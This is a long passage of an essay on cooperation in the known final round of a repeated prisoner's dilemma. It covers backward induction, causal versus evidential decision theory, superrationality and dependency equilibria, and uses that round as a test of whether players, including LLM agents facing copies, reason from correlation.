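# Cooperation in the Known Last Round of a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a Test of Correlation-Based Reasoning

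## What a known last round is meant to reveal

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play several rounds and see what the other did after each one. If they know how many rounds there will be, they know in the last round that the other player will have no chance to reward or punish their choice. Cooperation in that round therefore needs a different explanation from cooperation in earlier rounds. One possible explanation is that a player treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose.

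### The one-shot game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story that gave the game its name. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing is defecting.

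The payoffs are usually points instead of prison terms. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff for the player who chooses the row, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) call these values standard in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Other authors use different numbers, but the order of the payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A player scores most by defecting against a cooperator, then by mutual cooperation, then by mutual defection, and least by cooperating with a defector. For repeated play, it also matters that two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 6 points, while taking turns exploiting each other gives each only 5.

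If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives the player more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. To reach this conclusion, the player needs to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about the partner's intelligence, intentions or character. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

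Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both pay for their own streets, each ends up with 30,000 units, and if both spend on the climate, each ends up with 40,000. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other pays for the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that this can be the last money either fund has to give. They need that stipulation because otherwise each fund could have a reason to cooperate now so that the other would cooperate later.

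### Repetition and reciprocity

The familiar solution to the dilemma is to repeat the game. A player that defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points at the partner's expense, but it will meet the same partner again, and the partner will remember. Reciprocity here means cooperating because the partner will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection in later rounds.

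Two simple strategies show how this works. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 that steady cooperation would have brought. Grim trigger is harsher, because it cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects forever. A player that defects against it gets 5 points once and at most 1 in each later round. If two players both use grim trigger and care enough about the future, neither can gain by changing strategy, so they keep cooperating.

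All of this depends on there being a later round, so most research on the repeated game avoids a fixed ending. Researchers usually set a continuation probability, which is the chance after any round that another follows. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the game will almost certainly stop at some point, but the players never reach a round they know is the last. Leaving the number of rounds open is a standard assumption, as Pal and colleagues note, and it is meant to keep end-game effects out of the data.

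With a known horizon, where the number of rounds is fixed and both players know it, the ending comes back in. In the last round tit-for-tat has no next move with which to answer a defection, and grim trigger has nothing left to withhold. The extra 2 points cost nothing later, and the players face the one-shot game again. (Players who foresee this may start defecting sooner, and game theorists call that backward spread of defection unravelling.)

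Two players can be indistinguishable for ninety-nine rounds and still act differently in the last, because they cooperate for different reasons. A program that plays tit-for-tat to the letter will cooperate in round 100 if its partner cooperated in round 99, because the rule makes no exception for the last round. A player that cooperates to influence its partner's later replies will defect, since no replies remain. Only the second player is a reciprocator in the sense given above.

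### Copies, correlation and two theories of choice

A player has a different reason to cooperate when its partner is a copy, meaning a partner that runs the same decision procedure, exactly or nearly. Such partners are mostly a thought experiment among humans but ordinary among software agents, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may well use copies of the same agent to act for them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) lists what agents built on language models would need to share to be exact copies, namely the same underlying model, the same quantization (the coarseness with which the computer stores the model's internal numbers), the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Two agents that share a model but serve users with different instructions are near copies at best.

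Experimenters often produce copies through self-play, a game in which one model or policy controls both players. (A policy is a written or learned rule that determines what a player does given what it has observed.) The players may not know that they are in self-play. A model that doesn't know who its opponent is can hardly reason from their similarity, even if the two are identical.

Two events are correlated when one is evidence of the other, even if neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of tossing a coin that may be bent. If the first toss lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next, because it suggests the coin is biased toward heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. The choices of two copies are correlated in the same way. The same procedure produces both choices, so the copies will probably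 choose alike, provided they face the same situation. They do after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, but not after a round in which one exploited the other, and the correlation may then weaken.

Two theories of rational choice disagree about whether a player should consider such a correlation when it decides. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it, whether or not the act causes them. They seldom disagree in everyday decisions. Studying for an exam, for example, both raises a student's chance of passing and is evidence that the student will pass. The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something good that it does not cause, as cooperating is in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

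The causal reasoner defects because it believes that its choice cannot affect its partner's, and that defecting scores more points whatever the partner does. It therefore treats the likeness between the players as irrelevant. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious". The evidential reasoner cooperates because it believes that its copy will very probably have made the same choice, and 3 points for mutual cooperation are better than 1 for mutual defection.

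Philosophers have not settled whether the causal or the evidential theory is right. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that one family of examples supports the causal theory and another, due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, supports the evidential one. The study of last rounds can leave the dispute open because it concerns how a given player does reason, whichever way is correct.

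Such a study tests for correlation-based reasoning, in which a player treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose, and decides accordingly. A player can do this without holding any theory of rational choice. For instance, the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, so they can use the principle that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations".

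### The test

If two copies cooperate throughout a repeated game with no known end, each may be doing so because it expects the other to reciprocate in later rounds, or because it expects the other to be making the same choice in the current round. Both explanations predict cooperation in every round, so observing more rounds would not help to distinguish them.

A known last round helps show whether a player cooperates for the sake of later rounds or because its partner is a copy of it. Suppose a game has ten rounds, both players know this, and both have cooperated in the first nine. In round ten, cooperation can no longer be repaid. A player that cooperated only for the sake of later rounds should now defect, earning 5 points if its partner cooperates, or 1 point instead of 0 if its partner defects. But the partner is as much a copy as it was in round one, so a player that reasons from correlation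 has the same reason to cooperate as before.

Predicting defection in round seven of a ten-round game requires assuming that players look ahead, expect each other to look ahead, and so on. Predicting it in the last round requires none of this. Pal and colleagues observe that defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about its partner. That is right as long as the player holds this belief fixed while comparing its options. A player that reasons from correlation does not, because when it supposes that it will defect, it expects its partner to defect too. In the last round, the two kinds of reasoning therefore differ only in whether that belief is held fixed.

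A one-shot game also has no later rounds, and similarity can support cooperation there too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives a number measuring how different the two policies are before it acts. A policy that cooperates when the number is low and defects when it is high will cooperate with its own copy and defect against very different policies. A person who submits a policy more inclined to defect changes the number the other policy receives, which makes that policy defect more often. A causal reasoner could therefore approve of cooperating. A plain last round has no such signal, and nothing a player does in it can affect the partner's move in that round.

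Unlike a single game, the last round comes with a history. The nine earlier rounds can show a player how closely its partner's behaviour matches its own, and they show an observer whether the player cooperated when its choices could still affect later rounds. Defection that begins only at the end, after earlier cooperation, reveals a good deal about reciprocity, whereas defection in every round reveals nothing specific about it.

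### Other reasons to cooperate at the end

Players have reasons to cooperate other than reciprocity and correlation, and several of these, like correlation, still apply in the last round. Cooperation in that round therefore doesn't by itself show that a player is reasoning from correlation.

The most obvious other reason to cooperate is concern for the partner. A player that values the partner's points as highly as its own will compare the joint totals in the payoff table. If the partner cooperates, the total is 6 when the player cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the partner defects, the totals are 5 and 2. Cooperation is therefore the dominant choice for that player in every round, including the last, without any reasoning about copies. Similarity can even be the source of such concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins are more likely than strangers to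 cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but nothing suggests that they do so by reasoning from correlation.

A language model may lean towards fairness because of its training or because of a few words in its prompt. To steer models towards altruism, Pal and colleagues added sentences such as "Think about fair outcomes" and "Be a saint" to their prompts. A model that cooperates in round ten after reading either sentence may just be following that instruction. When Kundu and colleagues sort models' written reasoning by the justifications it contains, they accordingly count reasoning from similarity separately from concern for the common welfare.

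Other players never think about the end of the game. Examples include a program that strictly follows tit-for-tat, a person who has fallen into a habit over nine rounds, and a model that reads "ten rounds" in its instructions but doesn't use that information.

Lastly, a player may doubt that the game ends after round ten. It may suspect an eleventh round, expect to meet the same partner in another game, or think that someone is watching and will treat it according to how it plays. Ordinary reciprocity or concern for its reputation can then fully explain what it does in round ten.

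An experimenter can narrow down the explanations for cooperation by also pairing the player with a partner it knows to be unlike itself. Kindness, habit and doubt that the round is really the last should produce cooperation with that partner too, whereas correlation-based reasoning should not. This comparison would not distinguish such reasoning from a preference for one's own kind, since a player with that preference would favour its copy regardless of what its own choice indicates about the copy's.

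## Why self-interested reciprocators should defect at the end

Suppose a player cares only about its own points and knows that its partner will play tit-for-tat for ten rounds. If the player cooperates throughout, it earns 3 points a round, or 30 in total. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, it earns 27 points and then 5, for a total of 32. If it first defects in round 9, it earns 24 points from the first eight rounds and 5 in the ninth, but its partner then defects in round 10, where the player can get at most 1, for a total of 30. The player therefore does best by cooperating while its partner can still respond and defecting in the last round.

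Now suppose the partner has made the same calculation and will play tit-for-tat for nine rounds, then defect in round 10 whatever has happened. A player that waits until round 10 to defect now gets 27 + 1 = 28, while one that defects from round 9 gets 24 + 5 + 1 = 30. The only reason to cooperate in round 9 was to keep the partner cooperating in round 10, which is no longer possible. If the partner foresees this too and defects from round 9, the player should start defecting in round 8.

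| Partner defects from | Player's total if it starts in the same round | Player's total if it starts one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Never (tit-for-tat throughout) | 30 (never defects) | 32 (starts in round 10) |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 |
| Round 8 | 24 | 26 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Round 1 | 10 | No earlier round |

Defecting one round before the other player always gains 2 points, because the player gets 5 instead of 3 in that round and the payoffs in later rounds don't change. Each player therefore has a reason to defect earlier than the other, and this stops only when both defect from the first round. They then earn 10 points each, a third of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

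### The argument from the last round to the first

The table begins with a tit-for-tat partner, but backward induction gives the same result without that assumption. It solves a game from its last round to its first, taking the solution to the later rounds as given at each step.

Round 10 is a one-shot game, whatever the players did before, so both defect and get 1 point each. In round 9 they know they will each get that point whatever they do now, so they can add 1 to every payoff. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4, mutual defection 2, defecting on a cooperator 6 and cooperating with a defector 1. Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change which payoffs are larger, so defection is still better against either choice, and both players defect. In round 8 they add 2 and defect for the same reason. The reasoning continues back to round 1, where they add 9, which makes the four payoffs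 12, 10, 14 and 9, and they still defect.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unconditional defection by both players is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the horizon is known. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten, requires this after every possible history, including histories that the two strategies would never produce. For example, a player could plan to defect always unless its partner cooperates in round 5. Against a partner that always defects, this plan scores as well as unconditional defection because its condition is never met. Selten's standard still rules it out, because cooperating after round 5 would be a bad choice if the partner did cooperate in that round.

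### Two claims that need very different assumptions

The argument contains a claim about the last round and a claim about all ten, and the first is much easier to defend. Let *p* be the probability the player assigns to its partner cooperating in round 10. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average, while defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The difference is 1 + *p*, so defecting earns between 1 and 2 points more whatever *p* is, and the player does not need to predict what its partner will do, just as in the one-shot game.

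Round 9 is different because the best choice depends on what the partner is likely to do in round 10. Suppose the player expects its partner to play tit-for-tat through round 9, then defect unprovoked in round 10 with probability *q*. Waiting until round 10 to defect earns 32 − 4*q* on average, while defecting from round 9 earns 30, so defecting early is better only if *q* is more than one half. A player can therefore be certain that it will defect in round 10 and still be right to cooperate in round 9, if it thinks its partner will probably not defect unprovoked in round 10.

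The earlier the round, the more the player must believe about its partner for the argument to justify defecting. To defect in round 9 of a ten-round game, it must expect its partner to recognise that defection is best in round 10. To defect in round 8, it must also expect its partner to expect the same of it. Defecting in round 1 requires nine layers of such beliefs, or ninety-nine in a hundred-round game. If the players are confident in only two layers, the argument shows that they should defect in the last three rounds but does not settle what they should do in the first seven.

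Players must also keep these beliefs whatever happens during play, and most of the philosophical dispute is about this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player who has seen nothing but mutual cooperation must still believe that its partner will defect next, "despite her never having done so before".

### What to believe after an unexpected move

Doubts about unravelling are nearly as old as the game. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) examined Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people will cooperate if the game is repeated. Recent experiments had shown little cooperation, which seemed to leave the conjecture unsupported. Lave described techniques that produced more cooperation, and thought that differences in method explained most of the disagreement. Such experiments can show that people don't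 follow the induction, but not where the reasoning fails, if it does.

*Rationality and Backward Induction* restates an argument that the economist Ken Binmore proposed in 1987. Binmore argues that a rational player keeps to the recommended move because of what it expects would happen if it deviated. But deviating would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when planning their response.

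Suppose a player opens the ten-round game by cooperating. According to the induction, no rational player does this, so the partner has to revise some belief. The partner might think the player misunderstood the game, follows tit-for-tat mechanically, or wants to appear to. On several of these hypotheses, the partner's best response is to cooperate for a while, which would make opening with cooperation a good move. Some critics conclude that the induction's assumptions are self-defeating, since they seem to imply both that a rational player always defects and that it would do better if it didn't.

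Robert Sugden, who published a critique of backward induction with the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1989, later examined the problem in a shorter game in *Rational Choice* (Sugden 1991). The game is a version of the centipede, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or go on. Player A can stop at once, leaving both with nothing, or pay £1 so that B receives £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that A receives £10. Finally, A either stops or pays £1 to give B another £10, and the game ends.

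| Where play ends | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| B stops | −1 | 10 |
| A stops at the last choice | 9 | 9 |
| A pays at the last choice | 8 | 19 |

At the last choice, A would stop because £9 is better than £8. B expects this, so B would stop one move earlier and take £10 instead of £9. A expects that, so A stops immediately and gets £0 instead of losing £1, and both players miss the chance of £9.

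If A pays the first pound, B must conclude that A is irrational, that A thinks B is irrational, or that some more remote belief about beliefs has failed. Sugden thinks the first conclusion would be reasonable. B must then estimate how likely an irrational A is to pay again at the last choice. If B puts the chance above one in ten, going on is worth more than the £10 B gets by stopping. And if A expects B to make such an estimate, A should pay the first pound. The conclusion that A stops at once therefore depends on assuming that B's estimate would be no higher than one in ten. The argument's premises, which were all about rational people, don't include this assumption about how irrational people behave.

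### Repairing the argument

Defenders of backward induction have mostly replied by weakening its assumptions. In *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), Broome and Rabinowicz accept that it is dubious to assume the players will keep believing in each other's rationality however the game develops. They assume only that the players share this belief at the beginning and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move. They argue that this is enough for backward induction to work in the centipede game.

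In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), the economist Robert Aumann gives a proof that does not depend on what would follow an irrational move. The proof assumes that, before play starts, it is common knowledge that both players will choose rationally wherever play actually arrives. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Suppose play reaches the last point it could reach under this assumption. The player who moved just before that point knew that the game would end there, and could have gotten one point more by ending it first. A rational player would therefore have stopped, so play could not have reached that point. This contradiction arises at every point except the first move of the game, so the first player stops immediately.

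Stopping ends the centipede game, but defecting does not end a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Rabinowicz's earlier defence, *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), covered only games in which the recommended move ends the game. Something like Aumann's reasoning still works here, though. Suppose that rational players who trust each other's rationality could sometimes cooperate, and consider the latest round in which either of them would. After that round, both defect to the end and get 1 point a round. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect, gaining a point or two immediately, and then keep defecting to guarantee at least 1 point in every later round. Cooperating in that round would therefore be a mistake, so there can be no such round.

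This is a good argument, but it does not answer Sugden's objection. Sugden had already considered almost the same assumption, a common belief in rationality that lasts until something contradicts it, and had agreed that A must then stop at once. He objected that the assumption implicitly restricts what B may believe about an irrational A. In the ten-round game, it likewise restricts what a partner may infer from cooperation in round 1. If the partner would respond by cooperating for several rounds, a rational player should cooperate in round 1, and the conclusion that both always defect would be false. Players may hold beliefs that prevent this, but rationality does not require them to.

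Other defenders have tried to make past irrationality irrelevant. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) finds that, in certain games, backward induction requires only that each player know the players will be rational at later points, even if they were not rational earlier. But an earlier lapse is some reason to expect another, so critics can ask how a player would know this. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument*, a direct response to Pettit and Sugden, does not require players to believe they will be rational later, only that they not believe they will be irrational. It argues that deciding to do something justifies a presumption that one will do it. But a surprising run of cooperation is the sort of evidence that might overturn that presumption.

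### Aumann's theorem and what it covers

Aumann's earlier and more general result, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), is that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows the backward induction path. In such a game, the players move one at a time and know every earlier move. The repeated prisoner's dilemma does not qualify because both players choose simultaneously in each round, although a version in which they take turns would. The theorem also assumes a strong form of rationality, which Aumann calls substantive rationality. It requires that a player would choose rationally at each of its decision points, even those it knows play will never reach.

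Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* carries out the proof in Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal argument, so there is no need to doubt it. Binmore complains that the literature often analyses the wrong model, though it seldom makes mistakes in the analysis. Aumann insists that the theorem implies nothing about what players would do if play left the prescribed path. Binmore considers this limitation fatal, because whether it is wise to stay on a path depends on what would happen if a player left it.

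Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, which appears to contradict Aumann's result. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that the two results can both be correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker differ on what it means to say that a player *would* be rational if it *were* to reach a given point. Binmore later accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets what it means for the players to know something.

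I think the critics have the stronger argument about the early rounds, though they have established only a modest claim.

Rational players may cooperate in the early rounds, but they don't have to. Two perfectly rational players might start defecting in round 1, round 6 or round 9, depending on what they expect of each other. The round in which a player starts defecting is therefore better evidence of its expectations than of its ability to reason, and cooperation in round 6 needs no special explanation.

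### What is left of the last round

The objections above all depend on what the partner will do in later rounds, and there are none after round 10. Suppose the partner surprises the player by cooperating in round 9. The player may decide that the partner is kind, confused or committed to tit-for-tat, and so raise *p*, the chance that it will cooperate again. But the advantage of defecting is 1 + *p*, which rises too. A self-interested player therefore expects to gain most from defecting when the partner seems most likely to cooperate.

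A few ways of relaxing the theory allow for cooperation even in round 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which players are indifferent between totals that are nearly equal. Defecting on tit-for-tat in the last round turns 30 points into 32, and in a game of a hundred rounds it turns 300 into 302, which a player might not think worth the trouble. Other models limit the players' memory or computing power, and a player that can't count the rounds can't treat the tenth differently from the ninth. Doubt about what type of player the partner is, by contrast, can make cooperation worthwhile until late in the game but gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in the last round.

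### The premise that a copy puts in question

The calculation for round 10 compared 3*p* with 1 + 4*p*, using the same *p* in both, so it treated the partner's move as independent of the player's. That is reasonable between strangers, but a player that reasons from correlation will use a different *p* for each of its possible moves against a copy. An exact copy in the same situation makes the same choice, so the outcomes worth 5 and 0, which require the two players to choose differently, do not occur.

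The earlier steps depend on the same premise. Each step in the first table gains 2 points because one player starts defecting a round before the other. Two exact copies with matching histories will start defecting in the same round, so only the middle column describes games they can play. In that column, players that never defect get the highest total, 30, and each round of defection lowers the total by 2, to a minimum of 10.

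The critics' case against unravelling neither relies on this point nor implies it. Binmore, who did much to undermine the prediction of defection in early rounds, also wrote a long rebuttal of the argument for cooperating with a replica.

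## Why a player facing a copy may cooperate at the end

Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, 2 more than cooperating throughout. The gain depends on the partner still cooperating in round 10. A copy with the same plan also defects in that round, so each player gets 27 points from the first nine rounds and 1 from the last.

| Player's plan | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against a copy with the same plan |
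|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 28 |
| Play tit-for-tat for all ten rounds | 30 | 30 |

If the player changes its plan, a tit-for-tat partner's plan stays the same, but a copy's plan will have changed too. A player that knows it faces an exact copy, and treats its own plan as evidence of the copy's, will therefore prefer to cooperate in the last round and get 30 points rather than 28.

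### How close the copy has to be

Few partners are exact copies. Let *p* now be the probability that the partner makes the same move as the player in round 10, whichever move that is. If the player cooperates, it gets 3 points with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so its expected score is 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 point with probability *p* and 5 points with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 5/7 (about 71%).

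At a match probability of 0.9, for example, cooperating earns an average of 2.7 points and defecting 1.4. At 0.6, cooperating earns 1.8 and defecting 2.6. The threshold is the same if the player compares the two ten-round plans in the table, because the first nine rounds add 27 points to every total.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5, so *p* must exceed 2/3. In their example of the two charitable funds, it must exceed 3/4. An experimenter who wants to see correlation-based cooperation could therefore make defection less tempting. But the result would be harder to interpret, because a player with only mild concern for its partner would also cooperate.

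### Why unravelling has no first step

Backward induction starts from the claim that both players will defect in round 10 whatever has happened before. Two copies that reason from correlation reject that claim. They expect to cooperate in round 10, so neither has a reason to defect in round 9 to get ahead of the other.

Backward induction can also lead the copies to cooperate in every round. If both will cooperate in round 10, that adds 3 to every payoff in round 9. This doesn't change which move is better, so they also cooperate in round 9 if *p* is above 5/7, and so on back to round 1. If *p* is below 5/7, they defect in round 10, and cooperation can unravel from there as usual.

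Binmore and Sugden's objections to backward induction, by contrast, leave the case for defecting in round 10 untouched.

### From symmetry to Newcomb's problem

The idea is older than the debate about copies. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players in a symmetric game must choose alike. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The philosopher Lawrence Davis made a similar argument in 1977.

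Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) discusses Davis's premise as the "mirror principle", which holds that players in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument incomplete, because two players who both defect have also acted in the same way. The principle doesn't explain why rational players would both cooperate instead.

In 1975, the political scientist Steven Brams connected the dilemma with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had published six years earlier. In this problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more, yet the people who get the million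 are nearly always those who take only the opaque box. Brams assumed that both players in the prisoner's dilemma are similarly predictable.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. Replacing the other prisoner with a predictor turns this into Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought the replacement changed nothing important, because one way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of that person in the same situation and watch. The other prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one.

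A poor replica may be good enough. With Lewis's payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate if the match probability, averaged over the two possible choices, exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the thousand dollars at stake in the prisoner's own choice is so small beside the million. But the replica does have to predict better than chance. Two prisoners who each toss a coin are perfectly alike in how they choose, but one toss is no evidence of the other, and Lewis notes that every theory then favours defecting. (Lewis himself thought defecting was rational however alike the prisoners were.)

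The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave this kind of cooperation its best-known name, superrationality, in his June 1983 column *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. As Fourny (2017) explains, a superrational player in a symmetric game expects another superrational player to pick the same strategy, and takes this into account when choosing. Hofstadter never published a full theory, but the researcher Abram Demski draws from his examples the principle that a player should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy. Players who are not copies can also cooperate this way if both are superrational and each knows that the other is.

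In 2008 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined humanity playing a game known to last exactly 100 rounds against an AI that wants only paperclips, and asked whether rational players would defect in every round. Neither side cares about what the other wants, so concern for the other player cannot explain cooperation. The players are also not copies, so any correlation between their choices has to come from similar reasoning despite their different goals. The example is less useful as a test of the last round, because someone who rejects the unravelling argument could agree that constant defection is absurd and still expect defection in round 100.

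Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory, which evaluates the possible outputs of a decision procedure on the assumption that everything running that procedure produces the same output. A player that follows it cooperates with an exact copy in the last round, as an evidential reasoner does, so this case does not distinguish the two theories. They can disagree when a correlation has some source other than a shared procedure.

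### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's *dependency equilibrium* applies the idea to games in general, including asymmetric ones. In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares its moves while holding its belief about the partner fixed. Spohn lets that belief vary with the player's own move. An assignment of probabilities to the possible pairs of moves is a dependency equilibrium if every move a player makes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for that player, where each move's expected payoff is conditional on making that move.

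The following probabilities form a dependency equilibrium with the standard payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| **Player defects** | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Given that the player cooperates, its partner cooperates with probability 5/7, so cooperating is worth 15/7 points on average. Given that the player defects, its partner defects with probability 5/7, so defecting is also worth 15/7. Neither move is better, so the player can make both with positive probability. The 5/7 probability of a match is exactly the threshold derived above.

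Certain mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but ordinary conditional probabilities are undefined for a move that never happens. Spohn therefore approaches the certain outcome through a series of cases in which each player's probability of defecting shrinks toward zero. If, throughout the series, the partner cooperates at most half the time when the player defects, then defecting is worth at most 3 points, no more than mutual cooperation.

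Every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept makes cooperation rationally permissible but does not require it. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus note in *Dependency Equilibria* that cooperation becomes rationally necessary if players must also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both. This rule, which is an addition to the theory, supplies what the mirror principle lacked.

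Spohn came to the concept through repeated games. In an earlier paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn considers a person who faces Newcomb's problem once a day for a hundred days. If taking both boxes is the only rational choice on the last day, backward induction extends that choice to every day, and the person collects $100,000 instead of $100 million. Spohn considers this absurd but still finds backward induction forceful, and so rejects the premise that taking both boxes is the only rational choice in a single game. Backward induction then supports taking one box on all hundred days.

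The theory is less complete for repeated games than this example suggests. Spohn and colleagues define dependency equilibria only for games in which each player chooses once, and leave games with several stages for later work. Their definition can cover round 10 alone, or a single choice between ten-round plans, but it doesn't determine what players should believe after a surprising move in round 6. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies a related idea for agents that learn over many rounds.

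### The causal reply

Lewis argues that a prisoner is better off defecting because his partner will betray him or not regardless of what he does. Defection still dominates in round 10 for the same reason, since the copy has either already moved or is choosing independently.

A causal reasoner can accept that its copy will match its move 99% of the time, and that players who cooperate with their copies earn more. It objects only to letting its estimate of the copy's chance of cooperating depend on its own move. Knowing that the partner is a copy may change that estimate, but defecting scores higher as long as the estimate is the same for both moves.

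Critics ask why defectors end up poorer if defecting is rational. Lewis answered the same question about Newcomb's problem by saying that rational people have no chance of getting rich when someone rewards irrationality in advance. With copies, a causal reasoner can say that the cooperator had a better partner and would have earned 5 points by defecting against it. Spohn found the case for taking both boxes convincing for more than twenty years, but came to think Lewis's answer feeble. He argues that rational people should adapt to the conditions of success.

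Evidential reasoners also dispute the appeal to dominance, which works only if the relevant facts are independent of the choice. A student might argue that she will either pass or fail tomorrow's exam, and that in both cases she would rather have spent tonight at the cinema. Her argument fails because passing isn't independent of studying. Pointing out that defection dominates can't settle the dispute between causal and evidential reasoners, because they disagree about what kind of independence is required. Causal reasoners accept the dominance argument because the choice doesn't affect the copy's move, while evidential reasoners reject it because the choice is evidence of that move.

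Some economists describe cooperation with a similar partner as magical thinking, meaning a false belief that one's own choice influences the partner's. Spohn and colleagues reply that two choices can be statistically dependent even if neither causes the other. The choices may have a common cause, which for copies is the procedure they share.

Leslie (1991) makes a bolder argument, using an imagined universe with two exactly matching halves. A person who throws a stone at a bird in one half can be sure that a double is doing the same in the other. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and holds that it guarantees results as well as real causation does. The guarantee holds only for exact doubles, so a player facing a near copy can only assign a probability to the copy making the same choice.

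Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. Spohn and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers in which 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one.

The causal argument also depends on when the player decides. If a programmer writes a rule and then copies it, that one decision causes what both copies do in round 10. A programmer who reasons causally would therefore want the rule to cooperate with its copies. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple example in which programs can read each other's code. The program cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If two owners both submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one.

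Spohn extends the point to individuals, who can regard themselves as having chosen long ago and as merely carrying out that choice in the last round. A causal reasoner will answer that a player who can reconsider in round 10 has a new choice, which comes too late to affect the copy. Spohn accepts that players may reconsider and admits to "a remaining uncertainty" about this account of the prisoner's dilemma.

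### What nine rounds teach a player about itself

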